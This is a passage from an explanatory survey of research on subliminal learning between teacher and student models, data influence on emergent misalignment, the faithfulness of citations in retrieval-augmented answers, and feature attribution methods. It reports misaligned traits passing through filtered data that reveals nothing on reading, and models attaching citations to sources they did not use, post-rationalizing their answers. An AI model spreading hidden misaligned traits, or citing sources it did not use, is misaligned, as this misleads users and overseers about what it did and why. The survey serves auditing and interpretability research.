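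In most experiments, it mattered whether the teacher and student started from the same model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher's skill at counting letters passed to a student with the same base model, raising the student's accuracy by 32.5 points to 59.8%. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control, although direct training could raise its accuracy to 80.9%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, two families of open models.

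*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that transfer between different models is possible but usually very weak. In its experiments on small models, when teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, with a median increase of 35 points. When the two had different starting parameters and a different order of pretraining data, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

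Tang and colleagues also replaced every number in the teacher's sequences with a random one, drawn according to how often the teacher began a sequence with it. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in one family of small models, but only 5 to 36% in another. Where these frequencies preserve much of the transfer, part of the cause is a slight surplus of certain numbers across thousands of sequences, which nobody could see by reading any one of them.

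Training examples can even contradict the preference they instill. Gisler and colleagues had a dolphin-loving teacher model paraphrase sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures", and kept only paraphrases that a second model judged faithful. Students trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 18 points more often than students trained on a neutral model's paraphrases of the same insults. Paraphrases of sentences unrelated to animals had nearly the same effect, at 19 points. The effect was smaller for eagles and not statistically significant for owls.

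Subliminal learning can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model whose favorite animal was the wolf, using a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about its favorite animal, but it did so in fewer than 1% when the prompt introduced it as Qwen.

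Nief and colleagues saw no transfer when training adjusted all of a model's parameters. They concluded that the effect was an artifact of LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed that full training could also transfer a preference if the dataset was much larger. They also trained students on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, tuning the learning rate for each size of add-on. The student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the student whose parameters were all trained. Whether a set of numbers causes a preference therefore depends on both the numbers and how developers train the model.

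Askin and colleagues tested more harmful traits. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a misaligned teacher's answers to ordinary questions, after another model had removed the misaligned answers. The student's misalignment rate was 57.6%, compared with 6.7% for the original model. In another experiment, the student was trained on correct math solutions that the teacher hadn't written, learning to match the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word, and its misalignment rate was still 21.8%. The harmful influence came from the teacher's probabilities, so reading the solutions would not have revealed it.

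### Measuring influence on a concept

Influence functions usually estimate a training example's effect on the loss for one particular answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this favors examples that share incidental details with the answer. In one case, a misaligned model recommended buying a weapon for revenge and mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws in passing. The standard method traced this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

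Concept Influence instead measures how strongly a concept such as "evil" is active inside the model. A direction $v$ in the activations of one layer represents the concept. If $a(x)$ is the activation for a text $x$, the strength of the concept is $f_v(x) = v^\top a(x)$. Putting this in place of the query's loss in the influence formula gives

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{query}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

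A positive score means that giving example $z$ more weight would make the concept more active. (Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign.) For the revenge answer, this method found examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Those examples look more relevant, but they may not have done more to cause the answer. To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the original model on the rest, and measured its behavior. They also tried removing the lowest-ranked examples, which should make the behavior worse if the ranking is right.

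They did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and four datasets, which contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school math. Half of each dataset was harmful and the rest was ordinary. Another model rated the retrained models' answers for evil. On all four datasets, filtering by Concept Influence changed the ratings more than filtering by standard influence did.

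This is good evidence that Concept Influence chose examples that mattered more, but weaker evidence that examples matter more *because* they look relevant. A method could do well on these datasets just by ranking the harmful half above the ordinary half. A better test would remove only the examples the two methods disagree on, such as those about tax relief, and see whether the model's behavior changed.

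Kowal and colleagues also derived cheaper approximations. Leaving out the curvature matrix $H$, and ignoring how the activations depend on the parameters, leads to a score called projection difference:

$$v^\top\left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

Here $y$ is the training answer to prompt $x$, and $y'$ is the answer the model would have given without the extra training. The simplest version, Vector Filter, also drops $y'$ and keeps only $v^\top a(x,y)$. On 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, projection difference took 142, and Vector Filter took 57, which is about 20 times faster than Concept Influence.

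Vector Filter is faster because it measures only how strongly an example activates the concept, which is a kind of resemblance, and no longer estimates what training on the example would change. It worked well on the opinions and the medical advice, where many of the harmful examples sound malicious, but sometimes failed completely on the math mistakes. A math mistake need not look evil. In one example, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the answer doubles 48 instead of halving it.

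Resemblance can be enough to identify harmful data when the harm is open. Kowal and colleagues also used a collection of real conversations, 2 to 3% of which were toxic, and Vector Filter gave the best results. Training on only the 5% of the data that it rated safest lowered the evil rating from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100, and the score on a test of conversational ability was the same as after training on all the data.

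### Which bad advice matters most

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ran their main tests on data in which every example was bad, so that no method could succeed just by separating bad from good. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. They then removed a fifth of the data, chosen in different ways, and retrained the model 12 times for each way of choosing. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

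| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered the misalignment rate by only about five points, probably because the model could learn much the same thing from the remaining advice. The differences were larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the data at a time, without other examples that could have the same effect. The most influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower.

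Some of this reflects how well an example teaches bad career advice. A model trained on only the least influential fifth of the examples gave bad career advice slightly under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on all of them.

In another experiment, half the advice in the training data was good. Given a random bad example and a random good one, WildGuard would rank the bad one as more harmful 99.98% of the time. EK-FAC, the approximation to influence functions that Grosse and colleagues used, would rank the bad one higher 91.7% of the time. Yet removing the fifth of the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth, so WildGuard's greater accuracy at recognizing bad advice did not make it better at finding the examples that contributed most to misalignment.

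To find out what made some examples more influential, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each one for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential advice tended to be more clearly wrong and more assertive, but the correlation was only moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings also changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

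Two users asked how to explain a three-year career break in interviews. One of the most influential answers told the user to claim to have been working undercover for an intelligence agency, while one of the least influential suggested saying that technology had been changing too quickly. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment from subtle errors than from blatant ones, so this contrast may not mean that blatant errors do the most harm. Paulo and colleagues report that they have no convincing explanation for the difference in influence.

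Which examples cause harmful behavior must depend partly on the model, so no rating based on the text alone could be right for every model. When influence scores for the same car advice were calculated for two different models, the correlation between them was usually between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, it was sometimes negative. Noise doesn't explain most of this disagreement, since repeated training runs of a single model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data by another model's scores also generally worked less well than using OLMo's own.

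### Auditing data by reading it

Reading the data is still worthwhile. In one set of experiments by Wang and colleagues, misalignment appeared only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, so removing most of the openly bad examples might have prevented it. But when another model wrote or graded the data, finding no bad examples is only weak evidence that the data is safe. Auditors also need to know which model that was and whether it is misaligned, as Gisler and colleagues recommend.

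Influence methods can find some of what readers miss. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested them on number sequences from teacher models that preferred a particular animal, using three student models and three animals for each. In one student model, training on the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest produced as strong a preference for dogs as training on all of them. The ranking worked less well for elephants. In another model, scores for whole sequences were almost useless for every animal except dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain these differences, so an auditor could not tell in advance whether the scores would work.

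A more direct check is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the data and test how it behaves. Nobody has to identify the harmful examples, but the check can detect only the behaviors that the auditors test for. They also need to test with the system prompts that the model will have in deployment. The student that mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when its system prompt called it ChatGPT would have passed the same test when the prompt called it Qwen.

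## Citations a model attaches and sources it used

Many AI systems look things up before they answer. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program searches a collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's own documents, for passages that seem relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. The model then answers, usually citing the passages with bracketed numbers. Readers tend to assume both that a passage supports the sentence that cites it and that the model used the passage to write that sentence.

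The second assumption depends partly on how the system makes its citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes the common designs. Some systems have the model answer from memory and then search for documents that support the answer. Others give the model passages before it answers, but run another search afterward to choose the citations. Either way, a citation can match what the model used only by luck, because the search picks it after the answer is finished. Many systems instead ask the model to write the citations along with the answer. These citations could show where each statement came from, but they aren't guaranteed to.

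### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the claim, and *faithful* if the document also was in the prompt and helped cause the claim. This definition of faithfulness is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's, which requires only that an explanation be accurate about the model. If a model misreads an article and cites it, the citation identifies the source of the mistake, but it isn't faithful under the stricter definition because the article doesn't support the claim.

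Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany and the model answers "Berlin", with a citation.

| Cited passage | How the model got the answer | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that Berlin is the capital | From the passage | Yes | Yes |
| States that Berlin is the capital | From memory, then found a passage that agreed | Yes | No |
| Praises Berlin's nightlife | From memory, then matched the word "Berlin" | No | No |
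| States that Bonn is no longer the capital | Partly from the passage | No | No |

The text is the same in the first two rows, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the answer and the passage. In the two middle rows, the model *post-rationalizes*, meaning it reaches an answer on one basis and then attaches a source that seems to fit.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. Then they copied a short phrase the model had cited, typically about four tokens, onto the end of a different passage and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. When they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's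 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage too.

| Where they planted the phrase | Questions | Phrase appeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered passage for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

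Wallat and colleagues summarize this as "up to 57% of citations" lacking faithfulness. The 57% is 273 of the 476 cases in which they planted a phrase in a relevant passage and the phrase came back in the new answer. Those 273 cases are 39% of all 702. The experiment doesn't measure how many of the citations users ordinarily see are unfaithful.

They also checked whether the altered passages could have supplied the answers. In those 273 cases, the model reproduced the phrase 57 times when it had only the altered passage and 111 times when it had the passages it originally cited. Most of the altered passages therefore probably didn't contain enough to produce the answer. But the model also failed to reproduce the phrase in most cases when it had the original passages, perhaps because some citations were unfaithful or because small changes to a prompt can alter the wording of an answer.

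Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage had to replace the original citation instead of being cited alongside it, as the Nixon passage was. In one example, the model first answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

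The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, the dataset that Wallat and colleagues used. It moved for 9.1% on QAMPARI and 14.8% on HAGRID, which are also based on Wikipedia, but for only 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages. These rates count every claim, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan also asked how often the model would have cited the same passage with nothing planted in it. In the test above, it essentially never would have. Deleting the four words restores the original prompt, and they had set the model to always choose the most probable token, so it would repeat its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that claim.

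The control made a large difference in another version, where they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. When they counted a citation to that passage anywhere in the new answer, planting lowered the rate from 100% to between 79 and 90%. The rate without planting was 100% because they had picked passages that the answer cited. Without this control, the 79 to 90% would have looked like widespread post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, planting had an effect of about 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues had also counted only citations attached to the planted phrase, so this control doesn't explain away their 55%.

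Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. Two of the agents post-rationalized about as often as the original model, and the third was three points worse on RAGTruth. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more. The null result makes sense, since the training didn't reward citing the right passage. It may not hold for agents in normal use, because the test gave them fixed passages and they usually do their own searching.

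Even if the citation moves, the model may have used the original source. It may have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article both times and then chosen a citation by matching words. The planting test changes the citation while the answer stays the same, so it shows what causes the citation, not the answer. If a few matching words can redirect a citation, the citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

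Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may just have been following instructions, since the prompt told it to answer only from the numbered passages and the altered passage contained the claim's words after the planting. In the Batman example, a passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to stating the claim. They did not check by hand how many of their cases were like this.

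### Replacing a fact with a false one

Finding out where a model's answer came from requires changing something that could alter the answer. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model then gave the false number, and from memory if it still gave the original.

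When the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated that date. When they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model gave the real date, 1037, and cited two passages for it.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Claims from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 8.2% |
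| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models generally relied on memory more often, perhaps because they have memorized more. Size isn't the only factor, since Llama relied on memory more often than a Qwen model nearly twice as large. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89 to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

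These rates depend on the details of the test. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the correct year in a title like "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this cut the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model's rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. It is reasonable for a model to reject a passage that dates the iPhone to 1967, and Abbas and colleagues concede that their test partly measures "resistance to contradicting evidence".

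In about a quarter of the cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false number but also mentioned the one from its memory and said that the source seemed wrong. These cases count as claims from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

The harder problem is that a conflict test shows which source a model follows when its memory and the passages disagree, but in ordinary use they mostly agree. Suppose a passage correctly gives 2007 as the year of the first iPhone. A model might answer from memory, but follow the passage if the date were changed to 1967. The test would then wrongly attribute its original answer to the passage. Another model might normally take the date from the passage, but use memory when the date looks absurd, so the test would wrongly attribute its original answer to memory. The true rate for ordinary citations could therefore be higher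 or lower than 8.2%.

Some evidence suggests that the first kind of error could be large. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, and for 191 of those it followed the altered passages. The test doesn't show whether the model had used its memory or the passage for those 191 claims before anyone changed the number. If either was enough on its own, there may be no single right answer.

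### Why checking for support doesn't reveal the source

Developers usually check citations with an entailment model, which judges whether a claim follows from a text. Abbas and colleagues tested whether this kind of checker could tell which claims a model drew from memory and which it drew from the passages. They measured how often the checker rated a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, so guessing would score 0.5. Their main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, no better than chance.

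One explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. This is a good explanation in ordinary use. If the model remembers 2007 and the cited passage also gives 2007, the passage supports the claim whether or not the model used it, so even a perfect checker of support would give the same verdict in both cases.

But this can't explain why the checker failed in the experiment, because Abbas and colleagues had removed the original number from the passages. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the cited passages contained the claimed number for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. Searching for the number would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly, yet the checker rated the claims from memory as slightly *better* supported. So this result is mainly evidence that entailment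 models can miss a wrong date. The more basic problem is real, but it is the argument about agreement that supports it, not this experiment.

The best detectors that Abbas and colleagues tried compare the probabilities the model gives at the disputed number with and without the passages. If the passages hardly change those probabilities, the number may have come from memory. One such detector had an average score of 0.79, but for the 7-billion-parameter model its score fell to 0.65 among claims that the model could already make without the passages. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector measures what a model can already state more than what it used.

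Even a fairly good detector would raise mostly false alarms, because most claims come from the passages. Take an imaginary one that flags 80% of the claims from memory and correctly clears 70% of the others. If 8.2% of claims come from memory, then 1,000 claims include 82 from memory and 918 from the passages. The detector flags about 66 of the 82, but also about 275 of the 918. The share of its alarms that are right is

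$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.082}{0.80 \times 0.082 + 0.30 \times 0.918} \approx 0.19$$

Only about 19% of the alarms are right. Flagging could still be worthwhile if missing a claim the model made from memory is much worse than questioning a good citation. If it is $c$ times as bad, more than $1/(1+c)$ of the alarms must be right, so at 19%, $c$ has to be above about 4.2. In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, at most 45% of the alarms were right for any of the main models, so flagging did more harm than good when both errors counted equally.

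### Deleting parts of the prompt

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, looks for causes by deletion. After the model has answered, the program makes many altered prompts, each of which leaves out every sentence with a probability of one half. For each altered prompt, it calculates the probability $p$ that the model would give the original answer. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

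$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the prompt includes sentence $i$ and 0 otherwise, $b$ is a constant, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 altered prompts were enough for the article of 98 sentences. The article was about Antarctica's climate, and the question was about the weather there in January. Two sentences received weights of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest weight was 3.06.

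ContextCite works well for finding text that changes an answer. In tests with *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document, it ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used it to help a model check its own answers. The model was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones when it saw only the highest-scoring sentences than when it saw the whole prompt. In this procedure, ContextCite first finds the sentences that caused the answer, and the model then judges whether they support it.

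Like other removal tests, ContextCite can give a low score to a sentence that fully supports the answer if another sentence or the model's memory supplies the same fact. It can also miss indirect causes. Suppose the answer is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The model can calculate the age from the birth year it has already written, so the age may appear to have no source in the prompt.

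When Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on claims by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 0.51 at telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages, about the same as guessing. Their labels record which source the model followed after they introduced a false number, while ContextCite measures how much each part of the prompt raised the probability of an answer. The score therefore doesn't mean that ContextCite is bad at finding causes. If a model could have answered from either source, deleting part of the prompt may have little effect, regardless of which source the model would follow if the two conflicted.

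### Looking for the source inside the model

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, argue that when a model's memory agrees with a passage in its prompt, no test of the output alone can show which one the model used. They instead compared the model's activations with and without the passage. The difference helped predict whether the passage came from Wikipedia text old enough for the model to have trained on or from newer text. But a model that trained on a passage can still read the answer from the prompt, and Yu and colleagues say that their method doesn't identify the source of any particular answer.

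A more direct approach is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) did this with prompts that contradicted the model's memory. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) object that this confuses where an answer comes from with how the model settles a conflict, so they built training examples without conflicts. They tested whether a model could recall a name without the passage that contained it. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, which left memory as the only source. Otherwise, they left the name in, and the model had to take it from the passage.

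On examples like these, a linear probe applied to the activations at the start of the answer scored about 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so differences in wording explain only part of the result. When the model knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory.

For questions that the model could answer from either memory or the passage, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues conclude that models prefer the passage when both are available. That may be true, but no independent evidence confirms those attributions. In every training example where the prompt contained the answer, the model also had to take the answer from the prompt, so the probe could have learned to detect either the answer's presence or the model's use of it. When Brink and colleagues put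 the correct answer into an unrelated passage, the linear probe's score dropped to 0.72 and that of a more complex probe to 0.54. The probes therefore seem to have partly detected the presence of the answer's words.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the decision to cite. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that stated the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measured how each change affected the model's likelihood of following its answer with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, rather than a period.

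Many components contributed to whether the model cited a document. The early layers seemed to detect that a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document, and later layers used that signal to determine whether to cite. The activations at the answer were not among the most important. When van Dort and Heuss took the components that favored citing and amplified them by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, and the accuracy of the answers barely changed. They suggest that citing may depend on matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

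If other models work this way, that would help explain why four pasted words can redirect a citation. But van Dort and Heuss traced what makes the model cite, not how it finds the answer, so they haven't shown that it answered without using the document. Their main experiments used one document at a time, which tests whether a model cites but not which passage it cites. On questions that required several documents, amplifying the same components increased the share of answers citing exactly the right ones, but only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

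### When a correct citation is enough

Someone who wants to know whether a claim is true, and who will open the cited page, needs only a correct citation. If a page they trust gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers, it supports that figure equally well whether the model copied the figure from the page or remembered it and found the page afterward. Abbas and colleagues therefore seem wrong to describe a passage that agrees with a claim it did not produce as "evidence lacking confirmatory power". A page found afterward may even add more than one the model copied from, because the model's memory and the page are then two sources that agree. They may not be independent, though, because the model could have learned the figure from the same page in training. A system that looks only for agreement will miss pages that disagree, so a reader who needs those has to search for them separately.

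The people who maintain a system need to know what caused an answer. Brink and colleagues describe an airline chatbot that told a customer there were 90 days to claim a reduced fare for a funeral, under a rule that didn't exist. The example is based on a real case, in which Air Canada was held liable for its chatbot's misinformation. Checking the answer against the airline's policy would have revealed the mistake, but preventing another requires finding what caused the first. If the chatbot took the rule from an outdated page, the airline can correct the page, but that may change nothing if the rule came from the model's memory. Even a correct citation can become wrong when a policy changes, because the model may keep giving the old rule while citing the page that now contains the new one.

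## Input features that matter to the model and those that look relevant

ContextCite scores the sentences of a prompt, but the idea behind it is older and applies to any kind of input. An input's *features* are its parts, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a review or the entries on a loan application. *Feature attribution* gives each feature a score, and a high score is supposed to mean that the feature mattered to the model's output. But people usually see the scores as highlights on a picture or text, and they can easily trust a highlight just because the highlighted part looks relevant.

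### Four ways to score a feature

A model takes an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and produces an output $f(x)$. The simplest score for how much feature $i$ matters to the model is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is how fast the output would change if feature $i$ changed slightly and the others stayed the same. *Deletion* replaces the feature with a neutral baseline value $x'_i$, such as zero or a blank, and measures how much the output changes.

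*Integrated gradients* moves the whole input in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to $x$ and adds up each feature's gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

These scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Shapley values can divide credit between features just as they divide it between training pages. If $v(T)$ is the output when only the features in the set $T$ are known, the score of feature $i$ is

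$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \text{ without } i} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

Take a model with two inputs and the output $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\, 1)$. If both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and either input alone would have been enough. With a baseline of zero, the four methods give these scores:

| Method | What it imagines | Score of each input |
|---|---|---|
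| Gradient | The input changes very slightly | 0 |
| Deletion | The input is missing and the other is present | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Both inputs rise together from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | The inputs arrive one at a time, in random order | 0.5 |

All four scores are correct. A removal test usually gives a cause a score of zero when there is a second sufficient cause, and the scores of one half divide the credit between the two causes.

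### An input the model never reads

Calculating a Shapley value requires deciding what the model's output is when some features are unknown. Two methods are common. *Conditioning* averages the output over the real cases that match the known features. *Intervention* sets the known features to their values and draws the others from their usual distribution, regardless of the known values.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this matters with a small example. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model uses only the first sensor, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Both sensors now read 1.

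| Known sensors | Expected output, conditioning | Expected output, intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditioning, the second sensor's Shapley value is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

and the first sensor also gets 0.25. With intervention, the second sensor gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0$, and the first gets 0.5.

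The second sensor's reading is excellent evidence about the output, since anyone who learns that it reads 1 can be certain that the output is 1. But changing the reading by hand would not change the output, because the model doesn't use it. If we measure importance by conditioning, a feature can therefore count as important just because it is evidence about the output, whereas if we measure it by intervention, the feature has to affect the output.

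Janzing and colleagues argue that intervention is the only right way to explain a model. They distinguish an object's features from the numbers someone enters into the model. Two sensors may agree because smoke sets off both, but anyone can enter a 1 for one and a 0 for the other. The model's output depends only on the entries, so explaining it doesn't require knowing why the sensors agree.

The creators of SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, had justified it by conditioning. Because conditional averages are hard to calculate, they approximated these averages by treating the features as independent, which amounts to intervention. Janzing and colleagues rejected the justification but thought the approximation was the right calculation. In their view, researchers who were trying to approximate the conditional averages more accurately were making the scores worse.

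Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the purpose. An applicant who was refused a loan wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the scores should be "true to the model". Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict defaults, then set applicants' highest-scoring features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features by interventional score. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the interventional score in a linear model like theirs is the effect of setting a feature to its average.

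One case for conditioning comes from biology, where researchers care about the disease and not about any particular model. An experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model trained on this data tends to pick one gene from each group of similar ones and ignore the rest. Conditioning spread the credit over the group and found more of the 40 genes than intervention did. A different kind of model, which spreads its weights over similar genes, achieved about the same result with interventional scores. It trained in seconds, while conditioning took six hours.

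Conditioning can also reveal that a model's inputs stand in for a feature the developers left out. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditioning still gave credit to body mass index, which the model never received, because it is correlated with the features the model did use. If the missing feature were race, a regulator would want to know that other features were standing in for it. But someone who read the scores as a list of the model's inputs would wrongly conclude that the model used body mass index.

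The main objection to intervention is that it runs the model on inputs that could never occur. Suppose a second model gives the same outputs as the first on all real data (1 when both sensors read 1, and 0 when both read 0). For the impossible inputs, it gives 0 at (0, 1) and 10 at (1, 0). At (1, 1), intervention gives the first sensor a score of 2.75 and the second a score of −2.25. Those scores correctly describe the model's formula, but they mostly reflect an output no user will ever see. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes this objection and adds that conditioning has its own drawback, since it requires a model of how the features are related.

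*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a version that uses knowledge of which features affect which others in the world, and separates direct from indirect effects. If education raises income and a model reads only income, education would get credit for an indirect effect. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that all these versions exist even though a theorem says the Shapley value is unique. The theorem applies only once someone has chosen $v$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends that every paper state which version it computes.

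### Maps that looked right

For images, the scores form a *saliency map*, a picture in which the important pixels stand out. By 2018 there were many ways to make one, and researchers often chose among them by how good the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and remade the maps.

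When the network's weights were randomized, saliency maps made from plain gradients changed, but those made by Guided Backpropagation hardly did, even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it calculates the gradient, and gives sharper pictures. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize the labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

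The maps convinced people because they showed the outline of the object. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces very similar pictures without any model. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the network answered "bird" can easily conclude that it used the outline. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

Integrated gradients had a milder version of the problem. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black background scores zero against a black baseline whatever the network does, and the object remains visible. With random weights, a bird was still recognizable in the map, although the ranking of the pixels' signed scores was uncorrelated with the original ranking.

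In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of images might explain the result. When a picture contains a single centered digit, a good map should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network might do so too. They made pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a rectangle, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted whichever object the network needed for its task, so the method depends on the model at least sometimes. But on the ordinary images people had been looking at, they couldn't use its maps to tell a trained network from a random one, and that part of the criticism still holds. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that such a test is too easy for passing it to show much.

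### Is attention an explanation?

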